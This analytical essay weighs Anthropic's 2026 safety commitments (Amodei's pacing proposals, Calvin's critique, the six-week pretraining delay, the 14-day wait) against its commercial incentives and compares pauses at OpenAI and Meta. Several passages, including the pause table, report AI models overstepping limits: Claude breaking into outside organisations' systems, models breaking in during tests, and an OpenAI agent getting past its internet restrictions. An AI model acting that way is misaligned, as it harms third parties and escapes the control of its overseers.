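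The complaint fits Amodei's November proposals much better. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits on the pace of frontier development. Testers could block a model's release or even its use inside the company. Anthropic in particular should take seriously the objection from start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

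In August, Amodei had replied to the charge of regulatory capture. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed to the exemptions it proposes for companies with low revenue or cheaper models. Kahn added that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

As with SB 53, the exemptions protect small start-ups but not a company about to become a serious rival. The communications scholar Dave Karpf made a related point from the left in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thought that Amodei believed what he was saying, but that all his proposals happened to benefit Anthropic, because the company already did much of what it wanted the law to require. He also observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

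### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October Calvin published a list of nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, and Amodei answered at length. The first four concerned speed: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating research, and the company's report that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research work. The rest were the withdrawn pause pledge, the weaker framework for state law, the draft bill, an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic had blamed a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, for cases in which Claude broke into outside organisations' systems, an explanation it later walked back.

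Amodei replied with his own list of steps that he said were commercially costly. Most were familiar cases involving SB 53, the biology filters, Mythos, the Pentagon, chip exports and Chinese-controlled customers. He added his June essay in favour of government power to block models, and the company's long public reports on risk. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he also cited a recent contribution of 5 percent in stock to a public benefit fund.

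Amodei called Calvin's first four items ordinary business that predated the call for pacing. He defended the next two and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

Amodei and Calvin were partly addressing different questions. Amodei showed that Anthropic gives up money for safety, and Calvin's first four items suggest that it is also speeding up AI. Both can be true at once. Anthropic also gave up more for some of Amodei's items than for others. It lost identifiable customers over China and knowingly risked many more over the Pentagon, while essays and reports mostly took staff time and political goodwill. The stock contribution may be the largest sacrifice, although giving shares away doesn't make a model safer. If it means 5 percent of the company, it was worth about $48 billion at the May valuation.

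Amodei's deeper answer was the "race to the top", his term for competing at the frontier so that Anthropic can show careful practices are possible and push others to copy them. When new recruits join because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. But this theory can justify almost any acceleration, since a bigger lead always means more influence. In November he acknowledged that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind. Those two admissions make it harder to defend every item on Calvin's list.

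### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, the company also transferred more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

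Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished such a model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would let each model help build its successor for 76 of those 90 days. A 60-day wait would leave 30 days, and a 90-day wait would leave none. Anthropic's shorter voluntary wait is consistent with its refusal since February to bind itself much more tightly than its rivals.

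The six weeks are a larger sacrifice, since Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if the company had stopped all progress for six weeks, it would have made about 92 weeks of progress at the old pace in the other 46. Delaying one stage of one model slows the company much less than a full stop would.

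Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides when its preparations are good enough to start. The best evidence that the delay is real is the share prospectus, because a company can be sued for lying in one. On 26 October Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and it listed the delay among the risks to its business.

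The prospectus also shows that the delay was already public when Amodei presented it on 30 November. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on Nasdaq eleven days earlier at an offer price of $83, and had since dipped below that. On the day of the essay they rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. It is therefore unclear how much the essay contributed to the rise, but investors at least didn't treat the six-week delay as a serious loss.

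Tech Trenches says Anthropic's warnings tend to coincide with product launches and fundraising. But in 2026 Anthropic launched products and raised money so often that almost any warning would have come close to one or the other. The prospectus is better evidence of motive than this timing, because Anthropic chose to delay its next model just before asking investors for $81 billion. A company interested only in its share price would have preferred to promise the model sooner.

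Whatever one thinks of its independence, METR's team inside Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by confirming when pretraining starts and examining which research jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", but according to Tech Trenches his essay didn't say anyone was checking the 14 days.

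### Pauses at OpenAI and Meta's position

OpenAI held back more than Anthropic did in 2026, mostly after its systems had misbehaved. The table also includes pauses that Anthropic announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward.

| Company | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of its Astra model |
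| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got past its internet restrictions |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits |
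| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Security, alignment and detection of misuse |

The Press Trust of India reported the second OpenAI pause, and Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the shelved release. A shelved release is easier to verify than a postponed training run, because customers can see that the product hasn't arrived. It probably also cost OpenAI more, since the company had already paid to build the model.

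These decisions are weaker evidence of OpenAI's motives. Its agents had attacked another company, and it faced a Senate inquiry, so even a firm indifferent to catastrophe would have had good reason to stop and repair its controls. OpenAI has few remaining ties to effective altruism, which suggests that a serious incident can slow a company down even without the movement's influence. OpenAI's pauses also meant that Anthropic lost less by pausing, because its closest rival was waiting too. Google didn't wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

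In September Mark Zuckerberg implied that slowing the whole industry was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He argues that each company can judge its own products, but this leaves the public as dependent on Meta's word as on Anthropic's. Meta did scale back its fight against regulation. It withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections, according to a reporter whom Mowshowitz quoted.

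On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a statement. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every leading laboratory to promise the same. Tech Trenches noted that the statement set no threshold or timetable and named nobody to enforce it.
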